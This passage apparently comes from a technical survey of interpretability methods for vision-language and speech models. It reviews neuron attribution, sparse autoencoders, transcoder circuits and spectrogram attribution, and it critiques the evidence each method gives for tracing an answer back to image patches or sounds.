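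Since GELU(0) = 0, this also compares the neuron with a switched-off version of itself. The two formulas give nearly the same score when $Z_k$ is large and positive, because GELU then barely changes it. They can give opposite signs when $Z_k$ is negative. At $Z_k = -1$, the activation is about −0.16, so the first formula gives −0.16 times the gradient with respect to $A_k$, while the paper's formula gives +0.08 times that gradient. Such a neuron is almost off, so the error is usually small. Schwettmann and colleagues call their score a rough heuristic. Like other gradient methods, it can also miss neurons that duplicate one another.

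The scores are small. In seven sample photos listed in the supplement, the highest score for one neuron at one patch ranged from 0.004 to 0.021. Adding 0.02 to a word's logit raises its odds by only about 2%, so no single neuron seems to decide the caption for any of these photos.

To find out which words a neuron promotes, the researchers applied the logit lens to its output vector $w_k$. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 decodes to "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Only half of the high-scoring neurons decode mainly to English words of three or more letters. Many of the others give fragments such as "onds" and "rog".

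The researchers also mapped each neuron's activation over the patches onto a 14 × 14 grid, enlarged the map, and kept only the strongest activations. Across 12 types of object, the high-scoring neurons' maps matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. In one photo, the horse neuron's map had an overlap of 0.36 with the outlined object, where 1 is a perfect match. The average map of the photo's top neurons had a higher overlap, 0.68.

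A neuron may be active at one image patch and affect the answer from another. In a photo whose top neurons mostly decode to words about cars and traffic, 19 of the 20 highest scores came from a single patch out of 196. The token at that patch might hold information about the whole image, like the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found. A map of activations would not show this concentration of scores, because it leaves out the gradient.

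### Switching the neurons off

Schwettmann and colleagues then switched off neurons in order of their scores. Switching off the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the original word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers made little difference. For one photo, switching off the top 100 neurons changed the caption from "a man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road", but switching off 6,400 random ones left it unchanged.

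This is good evidence that the high-scoring neurons affect the caption as a group. It provides little evidence about neuron 2019 alone, because the researchers removed at least 50 neurons at a time. The control is also weak, because many random neurons will be almost inactive on a given photo. Neurons that are as active as the high-scoring ones but decode to unrelated words would be a stronger control.

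The evidence connecting the photo to the neurons is weaker. The activation maps are observational, and BEIT mixes information between patches before GPT-J receives it, so activity at the horse's position doesn't prove that the horse's pixels caused it. Hiding the horse and measuring whether the neuron's activation fell would have tested this.

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) produced similar maps for LLaVA, which highlighted mainly the object the word named. The method did not work on InstructBLIP because that model passes only 32 image tokens to its language model, too few to map the picture.

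### Sorting neurons by modality

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tried to classify all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. They rescaled activations to between 0 and 10. An example counted as visual if more than four image tokens had activations above 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens had activations above 3. It could be both or neither. A neuron's probability of belonging to each class is the share of its 50 examples in that class.

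| Class | Neurons with a probability above 80% |
|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Text | 14.2% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% |
| Unknown (low activation on both) | 5.7% |

These add up to 30.8%, so more than two thirds of the neurons do not fit clearly into any class. The boundaries also depend on thresholds the researchers chose, which differ between images and text.

A more serious problem is that the classification depends on where a neuron is active, not on what activates it. The description comes after the image in the sequence, so the vector at the word "doughnuts" may contain information from the photo. A neuron that responds only to that visual information would count as multimodal if it was active on both the patches and the word, or as a text neuron if it was active only on the word. Running the same description without the photo would help distinguish neurons that respond to the text from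 those that respond to visual information.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responds to. They then used these descriptions to predict the neurons' activations, with GPT-4o for text tokens and an image segmentation program for image tokens. The predictions correlated weakly with the real activations, at 0.16 for visual neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal ones. A short label such as "concept related to lamps" therefore leaves out most of a typical neuron's behaviour.

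Only the unknown class was tested by intervention. Removing the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be unknown reduced accuracy on visual questions from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number of random neurons reduced it to 54.3%. Neurons with low activation therefore seem to matter less, but they still contribute to accuracy.

Where multimodal neurons appear depends on how researchers define them, which model they study, or both. Xu and colleagues found them mostly in LLaVA's later layers, while most of the high-scoring neurons in GPT-J were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

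### Groups of neurons for one concept

Many neurons may each contribute a little, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for whole groups of them in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They did this for 80 kinds of object in LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. Unlike a score for a single output word, their method can also handle names that take several tokens, such as "fire hydrant".

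They generated pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion and used its attention to find the patches showing the object. They then replaced those patches with noise near the start of the VLM's image encoder, before information could pass between patches. The VLM captioned each picture with and without the noise, and they compared every neuron's average activation over the two captions. For each picture, they kept the 100 neurons whose activation fell most with the noise.

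A neuron's degree of membership in the group for concept $x$ combines how often it made this list with how much it changed:

$$\mu_x = \text{Norm}\big(c_x \cdot s_x\big)$$

Here $c_x$ is the share of pictures in which the neuron was among the top 100, $s_x$ is the square root of its average change in those pictures, and Norm rescales the products to run from 0 to 1. Keeping only the highest values left an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of the total) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%). Related concepts tended to share neurons.

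Because this method changes the picture, it gives causal evidence that the patches affect the neurons. But the caption changes too. LLaVA-NeXT wrote "a dog swimming in the water" when the dog's patches were intact and "water with ripples" when they were replaced with noise. A neuron that is active whenever the model writes "dog" would therefore pass the test even if it took no direct part in recognising the dog. Feeding the model the same caption in both runs would remove the difference in captions.

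To test whether single neurons affect answers, Wang, Zhao and colleagues switched off LLaVA-NeXT's neurons for the objects in each image and for question words such as "what" and "how many". These made up less than 1% of the model's neurons. Performance on one question set fell by about 10%, while switching off as many random neurons had a negligible effect. Amplifying the same object and question-word neurons raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.51% to 64.74%.

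### Scoring neurons through the heads that feed them

A neuron can promote the right word for reasons unrelated to the current input. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) try to exclude such neurons with HONES, a method that tests whether a neuron's contribution depends on attention heads that matter for the task.

HONES first disrupts each head by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer. The heads whose disruption harms performance most become the task's critical heads, 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It then measures how far each neuron pushes the last position towards the correct answer:

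$$c_k = A_k\,\langle w_k, u\rangle$$

where $u$ is a vector for the answer, made by combining the output vectors of its words. Finally, it disrupts each critical head $h$ again, recalculates the contribution as $c_k^{(h)}$, and averages the falls:

$$I_k = \sum_h \omega_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; c_k - c_k^{(h)})\big]$$

The weights $\omega_h$ reflect the importance of the heads and sum to one. Suppose there are two critical heads with weights 0.7 and 0.3. A neuron that contributes 2.0 normally, 0.5 without the first head and 2.0 without the second scores 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. A neuron that contributes 5.0 in all three runs scores zero, even though it contributes more to the answer.

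The researchers tested HONES on four tasks that used the same 12,000 photos: answering questions, reading text inside a marked box, writing captions, and matching photos to captions. They located the neurons with 7,000 photos and tested them on 3,000 others. The table shows how much question-answering accuracy fell, relative to its original level, when they switched off the top 1% of neurons.

| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
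|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| Best rival (a gradient method) | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES without heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| At random | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Using the right heads clearly helps, but HONES selects heads by their effect on performance, whatever information they carry. A head that brings in the word "bed" from the question could matter as much as one that brings in information about the cat from the photo. A high HONES score therefore shows that a neuron supports the answer and depends on important heads, but not that the neuron carries visual evidence.

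### The ranking changes with the task and the photo

Wang, Hu and Jiang then compared the top 1% of neurons for each of the four tasks and found that most were on only one task's list. Switching off the neurons that were critical only for reading text made reading worse by 6.5% in LLaVA and 9.2% in Qwen, but slightly improved question answering in both. Switching off the neurons on all four lists lowered performance by only 0.2% to 5.3%, though this group was small. A list of important neurons for one task therefore poorly predicts which neurons matter for another.

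The ranking can also change within a task. All the photos contained writing, and the neurons that mattered most for captions were also used for reading text. The researchers covered the writing with neutral patches and repeated the test.

| Neurons switched off | LLaVA, writing visible | LLaVA, writing hidden | Qwen, writing visible | Qwen, writing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by questions, reading and captions | 14.3% | 4.4% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
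| Shared by questions and captions only | 5.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 13.3% |

*Fall in caption quality, relative to the original level.*

This experiment is the paper's best evidence about the image, because it changes both the pixels and the neurons. The neurons that captioning shares with reading affect captions much less when there is nothing to read, which suggests that their effect normally depends on the writing in the photo.

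Some of the paper's other figures may be copying errors. The paper reports that the pattern holds on other datasets, but the four largest falls there (36.5%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 5.35%) are identical to Qwen's main results for the whole top 1%, so they are weak support. Three rival methods also have the same text-reading results in both models, to two decimal places.

### One neuron, several meanings

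*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) explains that neurons are often hard to label because of superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that in text-only models, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently responded to other concepts.

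GPT-J's neurons have the same problem. Neuron 11916 in layer 6 decodes to "herd", "racing" and "horses", and it was among the top neurons for the photo with the horse neuron. It also ranked fifth for the photo whose top neurons mostly decoded to words about cars and traffic, perhaps because of "racing". Calling it a horse neuron would wrongly explain the second photo's caption.

A neuron with multiple meanings also complicates ablation, because switching it off removes everything it contributes. Haider and colleagues found that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, and that changing only one range of activation did less damage to other concepts. Another approach is to replace neurons with sparse features, which are meant to have one meaning each.

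### Testing both links

The claim that the horse in a photo caused the word "horse" through a particular neuron requires two links, one from the image patches to the neuron and one from the neuron to the word. Testing them separately is not quite enough, because the neuron might respond to the horse at the image positions but affect the caption only through its activity at a text position, where something else activates it.

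Activation patching can test the links together. The experimenter hides the horse, records the neuron's activations, and copies them into a run with the intact photo and the same text. Suppose hiding the horse lowers the neuron's activation at the horse's position from 4.0 to 0.3. These values and the probabilities below are invented.

| Run | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|
| Intact photo | 0.80 |
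| Horse hidden | 0.05 |
| Intact photo, neuron 2019 set to its values from the hidden-horse run | 0.78 |
| Intact photo, top 100 neurons set to their values from the hidden-horse run | 0.35 |

Here the neuron clearly responds to the horse, but resetting it accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.75 fall, while resetting the top 100 neurons together accounts for 0.45. The experimenter could conclude that much of the horse's effect on the word depends on these 100 neurons, but not that neuron 2019 is necessary for it. Resetting a control group would show whether the top 100 have more effect than other neurons that are just as active.

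## Can sparse autoencoders trace an answer back to image patches?

The sparse features that can replace neurons come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small, separate network learns a large set of directions in activation space, called a dictionary. Researchers train the SAE on activations saved from the VLM, whose weights stay fixed.

### How an SAE works

An SAE scores an activation $x$ against every feature in its dictionary, keeps the few highest scores, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

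$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

TopK keeps the $K$ highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. This gives $z_i$, the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the two $b$ terms to minimise the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Some SAEs instead keep every positive score and add a penalty to the error, $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$, which pushes most strengths to zero.

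In this invented example, each activation has two numbers, and the SAE has three features: "dog" in the direction (1, 0), "grass" in the direction (0, 1) and "bench" in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Each score is the dot product of the activation and the direction, the $b$ terms are zero, and the SAE keeps one feature.

| Activation of an image token | Dog score | Grass score | Bench score | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
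|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.4) | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.48 | Dog, 3.0 | (3, 0) | 0.16 |
| (−1.2, 1.6) | −1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Bench, 2.0 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

The second token gets a grass score of 1.6, although it contains only "bench", because the two directions overlap. Keeping only the highest score removes this false match. An SAE can therefore separate three concepts in a two-dimensional space if few of them occur at once. Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of features.

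### From a patch to a feature to an answer

To trace an answer to a patch through a feature, an experimenter has to find which image tokens activate the feature, work out what the feature means (usually from the images and texts that activate it most), and measure how the answer changes when the feature is removed or added. The first two steps only describe the activations, and a feature can be active on every patch of a dog, and only on dogs, without affecting the answer.

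*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes a set of features $S$ by subtracting their contributions from the original activation:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

Removing "dog" from the first token in the example leaves (0, 0.4). Removing it from the SAE's reconstruction instead would give (0, 0). This would also remove the 0.4 that the SAE failed to capture, and any change in the answer might be due to that loss.

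Even this test starts at the image token rather than the pixels. The encoder mixes information across patches, so the experimenter also needs to hide the dog's pixels and check that the feature weakens.

### Reusing features learned from text

The easiest way to get features for images is to use an SAE already trained and labelled on text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only text, but some of the features also responded to images. Anthropic reported that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded to pictures of the bridge as well as its name in many languages. This was early evidence that a large model can represent a concept in the same way whether it comes from a picture or a sentence. It didn't show that Claude used the feature when it answered questions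 about photos of the bridge.

The approach doesn't carry over to every model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well text SAEs could reconstruct image tokens in LLaVA-style VLMs they trained. Reconstruction was good only in the last layers when the language model was Gemma, and poor in every layer when it was LLaMA-3.1-8B.

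Their solution, VISTA, is to change the VLM. They kept the image encoder, the language model and the text SAE fixed, and trained only the projector. Besides the usual loss for predicting the text, they penalised image tokens that the SAE reconstructed badly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\big\|\text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\big\|^2$$

where $e^l$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$ and $M$ is the set of layers with the penalty. The labels of the most active features then matched something in the photo about three times as often as before, on average, in Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 encoder.

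Kravets and colleagues tested the features by editing image tokens. To replace an object, they added a multiple of another concept's direction to the tokens in the object's box, which could change the description "A running dog" to "A running cat". To remove an object, they subtracted a multiple of its own direction. They did this for 100 photos. A language model scored each new description 2 if the edit worked, 1 if it worked but the description also included invented details, and 0 if it failed.

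| Model or method | Removal, average score | Replacement, average score |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA with I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2 without the SAE penalty | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best rival, using SAEs trained on CLIP | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The replacement score is good evidence that a text direction at a few chosen tokens can control what the retrained model reports there. The removal results are harder to interpret because 49 of the 100 edited descriptions included invented details. In one case, removing a cat from a couch made the model describe a person sitting there. The researchers also chose how much to subtract instead of using the feature's actual strength at that token, so the edit may have pushed a token away from "cat" rather than just removing the cat.

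How accurately a feature can be drawn on a photo depends on the encoder. Kravets and colleagues took features whose labels named an object in the photo and checked whether the most active token was inside that object's bounding box. The token was inside the box in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP, although CLIP did better with larger language models.

LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP, yet Neo and colleagues found that its answers depended mostly on tokens on and around the object. Both results can be true if a feature can be strongest at a token the answer doesn't depend on, such as an outlier token that holds information about the whole image. A map of feature activations would then highlight the wrong place, and only an intervention would reveal the error.

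### Training on image and text tokens together

In *Line of Sight* (2025), Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a shuffled mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-Next-7B. They used 1.2 million captioned images and trained one SAE for each of five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active at a time.

Activating a water-related feature on every image token of a photo of a cannon on dry land led the model to describe a moat filled with water, so the feature can add water to a description. But because the feature was activated on every token, the experiment doesn't show that patches of real water normally affect descriptions through this feature.

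They also averaged the activations for each of two image classes, such as hay and pizza, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for turning one class into the other. A combination of only 20 SAE features changed the model's answers about as well as the full direction. The features therefore capture much of what the model uses to tell these classes apart.

Rajaram and colleagues derived directions from text, using LLaVA-Next's output matrix and its internal vectors for the class names. Neither kind did better than random directions when added to image tokens. These weren't SAE features, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one from Claude, but it does suggest that LLaVA-Next represents a concept differently in image tokens than in text.

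Human raters judged that later layers had more features with the same meaning in images and text. This may not help with attribution, because edits to image tokens had less effect in later layers. Erasing all the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were, though this test alone is weak because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also count as coherent. Many of the shared features may appear at image positions only after those positions have stopped affecting the output.

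A compromise is to start from a text SAE and continue training it on the VLM's activations. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tried training on image tokens, on text tokens and on both. Training on image tokens turned the features further from their original directions, especially in early layers, so the old labels are less reliable. The paper therefore uses the version trained on text tokens. That version can detect visual information after attention has moved it to the text tokens, but not at the image patches it came from.

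### The same concept in two directions

An SAE trained on both images and text may learn one "baseball" feature for photos and another for sentences, which researchers call a modality split. An experimenter who removes only the text feature leaves the photo feature in place, and may wrongly conclude that baseball had nothing to do with the answer.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, explain why this happens. Let $\phi$ be the direction of a concept in images and $\psi$ its direction in text, both of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. An SAE with two features can reproduce both directions exactly. If it has to use one, the best choice points halfway between them, and the share of each vector's squared length that it misses is

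$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Unless the two directions are identical, a large enough SAE achieves lower error by learning a separate feature for each. Ordinary training rewards only low error and sparsity, so this split is expected.

To measure how far apart the directions are, Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on image and caption vectors from CLIP and three similar encoders. They looked for pairs of features that tended to be active on the same photo and its caption. In CLIP, the two "baseball" features had a correlation of 0.67, but their cosine distance, $1 - \rho$, was 0.42. The angle between their directions is therefore about 55 degrees, and a single shared feature would miss 21% of their squared length. Even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, typical distances were well above zero in all four encoders.

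Some of this distance may come from the SAEs, since two networks trained separately may not find exactly the same direction even when a shared one exists. Two features can also be active together without meaning the same thing, as "baseball" and "stadium" might be. These encoders produce one vector for a whole image or caption, so the distances don't apply directly to the image tokens inside a VLM's language model.

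### Tying the two together

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage the split during training. For an image with feature strengths $z$ and its caption with strengths $w$, they add a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the photo activates one feature with strength 1 and the caption activates another with strength 1, this sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature with strength 1, the sum is only √2 ≈ 1.41. The same random set of features is also hidden from both inputs at each training step, so both can only activate features from the same remaining set.

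They tested the result by classifying images using only the sparse features of each image and each class name. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% with an ordinary SAE to 37.3%, just over half the 68.6% reached with the original CLIP vectors.

Lee and colleagues instead train separate SAEs and pair up their features afterwards, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This leaves the directions alone. They compared it with the group-sparse penalty on a version of CLIP that divides images into larger patches:

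| SAE | Reconstruction error on COCO photos and captions | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both, ordinary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One for both, group-sparse | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards was much better at finding captions and about as good at classification, without the extra reconstruction error. The near-zero scores for unmatched SAEs are expected, because features with the same number in the two dictionaries are unrelated.

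An SAE can also be trained to treat neighbouring patches as a group. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), Liao, Yang and Wei found that a feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that covered a park bench could also be active on the grass. They grouped patches that were close together and attended to one another, then trained an SAE with penalties that encourage a feature to cover a whole group and discourage different groups from sharing features.

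At layer 15, the average overlap between each region showing a concept and its best-matching feature rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. A typical feature may fit less well. The proportion of features with consistent explanations in images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5, though the new penalties applied only to image tokens. These gains are modest, but unlike the CLIP results, they come from inside a VLM that answers questions.

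### Do shared features reveal the model's concepts or impose them?

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the split is partly a product of ordinary SAE training. They prove that if a fully split dictionary can reconstruct a set of matching image and text vectors exactly, then so can another dictionary in which each matching pair shares a feature. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show whether a concept is really shared. But the proof adds one new feature for every pair in the dataset, so a million captioned photos would add a million features, too many to be a plausible list of the model's concepts.

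Lee and colleagues' analysis makes the opposite worry precise. They consider a simple SAE for a single concept, with a term of weight $\lambda$ that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same feature. The best solution switches from two features to one when $\lambda$ passes

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For the "baseball" directions, with $\rho = 0.58$, the threshold is about 0.53. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would produce two baseball features, and setting it to 0.6 would produce a single shared one, although CLIP was the same in both cases. Matching features afterwards has a similar weakness, since one-to-one matching pairs even features that have no real counterpart.

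Adding each direction to image tokens can give better evidence. If later layers treat the two directions alike, the text direction should change the answer about as much as the image direction does. In LLaVA-Next, the image directions changed the answer but the text directions did not, so a shared feature there would be at least partly a product of the SAE's training.

VISTA imposes the connection more explicitly, by changing the projector. Its replacement score of 1.46, compared with 0.06 without the SAE penalty, suggests that training created most of the correspondence. This is a reasonable way to build a more interpretable VLM, but it can't explain an answer from a VLM that someone else has already trained.

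### Circuits from patches to words

An SAE describes what an activation contains. A transcoder approximates what a feed-forward unit does. Both turn an input $x$ into a few active features and then into an output $\hat{y}$, and both minimise $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$, but with different targets:

$$\text{SAE: } y = x \qquad\qquad \text{Transcoder: } y = \text{MLP}(x)$$

where MLP is the feed-forward unit. A transcoder feature therefore connects something in the unit's input to something the unit adds to the residual stream, which lets researchers calculate how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones. The result is a graph called a circuit. Researchers at Anthropic (2025) describe the general approach as finding features first and then working out how they interact.

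Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, were the first to apply it to a VLM, Gemma-3-4B. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^\top J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ detects, and $J$ describes how the layers between them pass the signal on. If $a_s$ is 4 and the rest of the product is 0.5, feature $s$ contributes 2 to feature $t$. To make these contributions add up, the researchers fix the attention weights at the values they had for that particular input. The circuit can therefore show what an attention head carried from the cat's tokens, but not why the head attended to the cat instead of the curtains.

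Yang and colleagues gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth, and the output changed to Earth. This is causal evidence that those features affect the output. They also traced a picture of a six-fingered hand and found that features for "hand" strongly activated features for "five", while those for "six" stayed weak. They suggest this as a cause of the model's miscounting the fingers.

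These are individual cases, and the interventions used a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward units, so the original might behave differently. The circuits also stop at the image tokens. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout in the image encoder to connect tokens to places in the picture, and they report that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

### Do transcoders find the right patches?

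*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders with SAEs on the same model. The researchers trained both for every layer, with 40,960 features each. For a chosen word in a caption, they multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient of the word's score along that feature's direction and summed the results for each patch. They then removed the ten patches with the highest totals and measured the change in the word's probability.

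In the paper's examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs, and the transcoders' patches looked more relevant. But the paper reports this only for individual photos, with no average over a dataset, so it's unclear how large or reliable the advantage is.

The control paired photos with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top patches had almost no effect, but this would likely have happened whichever patches the method chose, because the image was irrelevant. The circuits are a better check, and they showed few connections between the image tokens and the answer.

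They also looked for signs of hallucination in the shape of the circuits, using 150 responses that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated (100) or correct (50). Circuits for hallucinated responses connected tokens that were slightly closer together (64.5 positions apart on average, compared with 69.6 for correct responses) and relied a little more on their strongest feature.

A classifier using five such measurements ranks a hallucinated response above a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the paper's random baseline. This is a weak signal from a small sample. Distances between tokens may also depend on the length of the question or answer, so the classifier might be detecting length instead of hallucination. The classifier also doesn't identify which patches or features caused a particular hallucination.

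### What the features leave out

No SAE or transcoder reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. In Damianos and colleagues' experiments, both left about 5% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. Yang and colleagues include the reconstruction error in their circuits as separate "error" nodes, which makes it visible but doesn't explain it.

The part an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-Next's image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only slightly. When they replaced the text tokens too, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent responses. They suspect the SAE reconstructed harder questions badly because it had learned mainly from captions and simple instructions. An experimenter can check for this problem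 by running the model with the reconstruction in place before removing any features. If the answer changes, the SAE has failed to reconstruct something the answer depends on.

The features' labels are also uncertain. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers named the Golden Gate Bridge feature after its strongest activations, but most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. A weak activation of a "dog" feature on a patch may therefore not mean "dog". Damianos and colleagues found that 45 of their 40,960 features were active for all 2,413 words and word fragments they examined, which no single concept could explain. Only 4 features were active for just one word or fragment, but a feature can respond to several words and still have one meaning, as a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy".

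The features also depend on the data used to find them. Yang and colleagues' transcoders left less unexplained when trained on images and text than when trained on text alone, with each version tested on the kind of data it was trained on. A concept that is rare in the training data may get no feature of its own and activate a broader one instead. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge this limit for VISTA.

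Dictionary size also affects the features. Lee and colleagues show that an SAE with too few features merges directions that are close together, even if they belong to different concepts. A larger dictionary may make finer distinctions. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, so that "truck" and "jeep", for example, can both belong to a higher-level "vehicle" feature.

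Suppose a small dictionary has one "dog" feature and a larger one has separate features for a dog's head and body. Removing "head" or "body" alone might not change the answer even if removing "dog" would, as with the two cats on the bed. An experimenter who finds that a feature has no effect should therefore also try removing related features together.

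## How is an answer traced to sound?

Researchers can hide, overwrite and patch sound much as they do images, but sound is harder to divide into parts. Suppose a recording contains a woman saying "I'm fine" in an angry voice while a dog barks outside. In a photo, the woman and the dog would usually occupy different areas, but in the recording their sounds add up to a single wave. The same half second can contain the word "fine", the sound of her voice, her anger and the bark. If muting that half second changes the model's answer, any of the four could be responsible.

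Her voice and anger can also be heard throughout the sentence, so muting one moment may have no effect on the answer, as with the two cats on the bed.

### What can be hidden

The simplest option is to mute a stretch of the waveform, the list of air-pressure values that makes up a recording (16,000 per second in many speech models). This hides every sound in that stretch.

A spectrogram makes it possible to hide smaller parts of a sound. It is a grid of time against frequency, and each cell shows how much energy the sound has at that point. Hiding the low frequencies can remove the rumble of a lorry and leave birdsong from the same moment, although a voice and a bark overlap too much to separate this way. *SPES* (2024) groups similar neighbouring cells into irregular patches, at three levels of detail, and hides them. It uses more patches for longer recordings to keep the patch size the same.

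The third option is to hide a whole word, using software that aligns the recording with its transcript to find where each word starts and ends.

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, identify the speaker, and work out the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. The researchers then made attribution maps for the same recordings with each of the nine models and measured how much the top fifth of two maps overlapped:

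$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_{20\%}(A_i) \cap \text{top}_{20\%}(A_j)|}{|\text{top}_{20\%}(A_i)|}$$

The researchers tried plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion, each on the waveform, the spectrogram and the vectors from the model's first processing stage. Agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations. LIME barely beat chance, the level at which two random maps would share about 20% of their top-scoring parts. Adding up the fine-grained scores within each word did not help. Agreement was high only when the researchers hid whole words, and only for the spoken commands.

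This test measures reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements agree, and a reliable map can still be unfaithful. The test also assumes that all nine models use the same evidence. For gender, where almost any moment of speech is enough, two models might rely on different moments and both maps might be right. That explanation is less plausible for commands, because hiding whole words showed that the models mostly depended on the same words. The disagreement between the finer maps is therefore probably due to the methods.

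### Why one word and not another?

When a speech translator turns "I have become a student" into Italian, it must choose between "diventata" (feminine) and "diventato" (masculine) for "become". The English words don't indicate which form is right, but the speaker's voice might. An ordinary attribution map for "diventata" would mostly highlight the English word "become", which explains why the translation contains that verb but not why the verb is feminine.

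*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) introduced contrastive maps for speech to deal with this. They score each patch of the spectrogram by how hiding it changes the probability of one word relative to the other. One way to express this is the model's preference for the feminine form:

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(\text{diventata})}{p(\text{diventata}) + p(\text{diventato})}$$

These numbers are invented:

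| Hidden part of the recording | "diventata" | "diventato" | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "become" | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| "I" | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Hiding "become" lowers the probability of "diventata" more, but only hiding "I" affects the choice of gender.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* to study translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian, with 309 to 453 gendered words per language and model. Hiding the top 1% to 20% of the spectrogram changed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases, and the researchers based most of their analysis on those cases.

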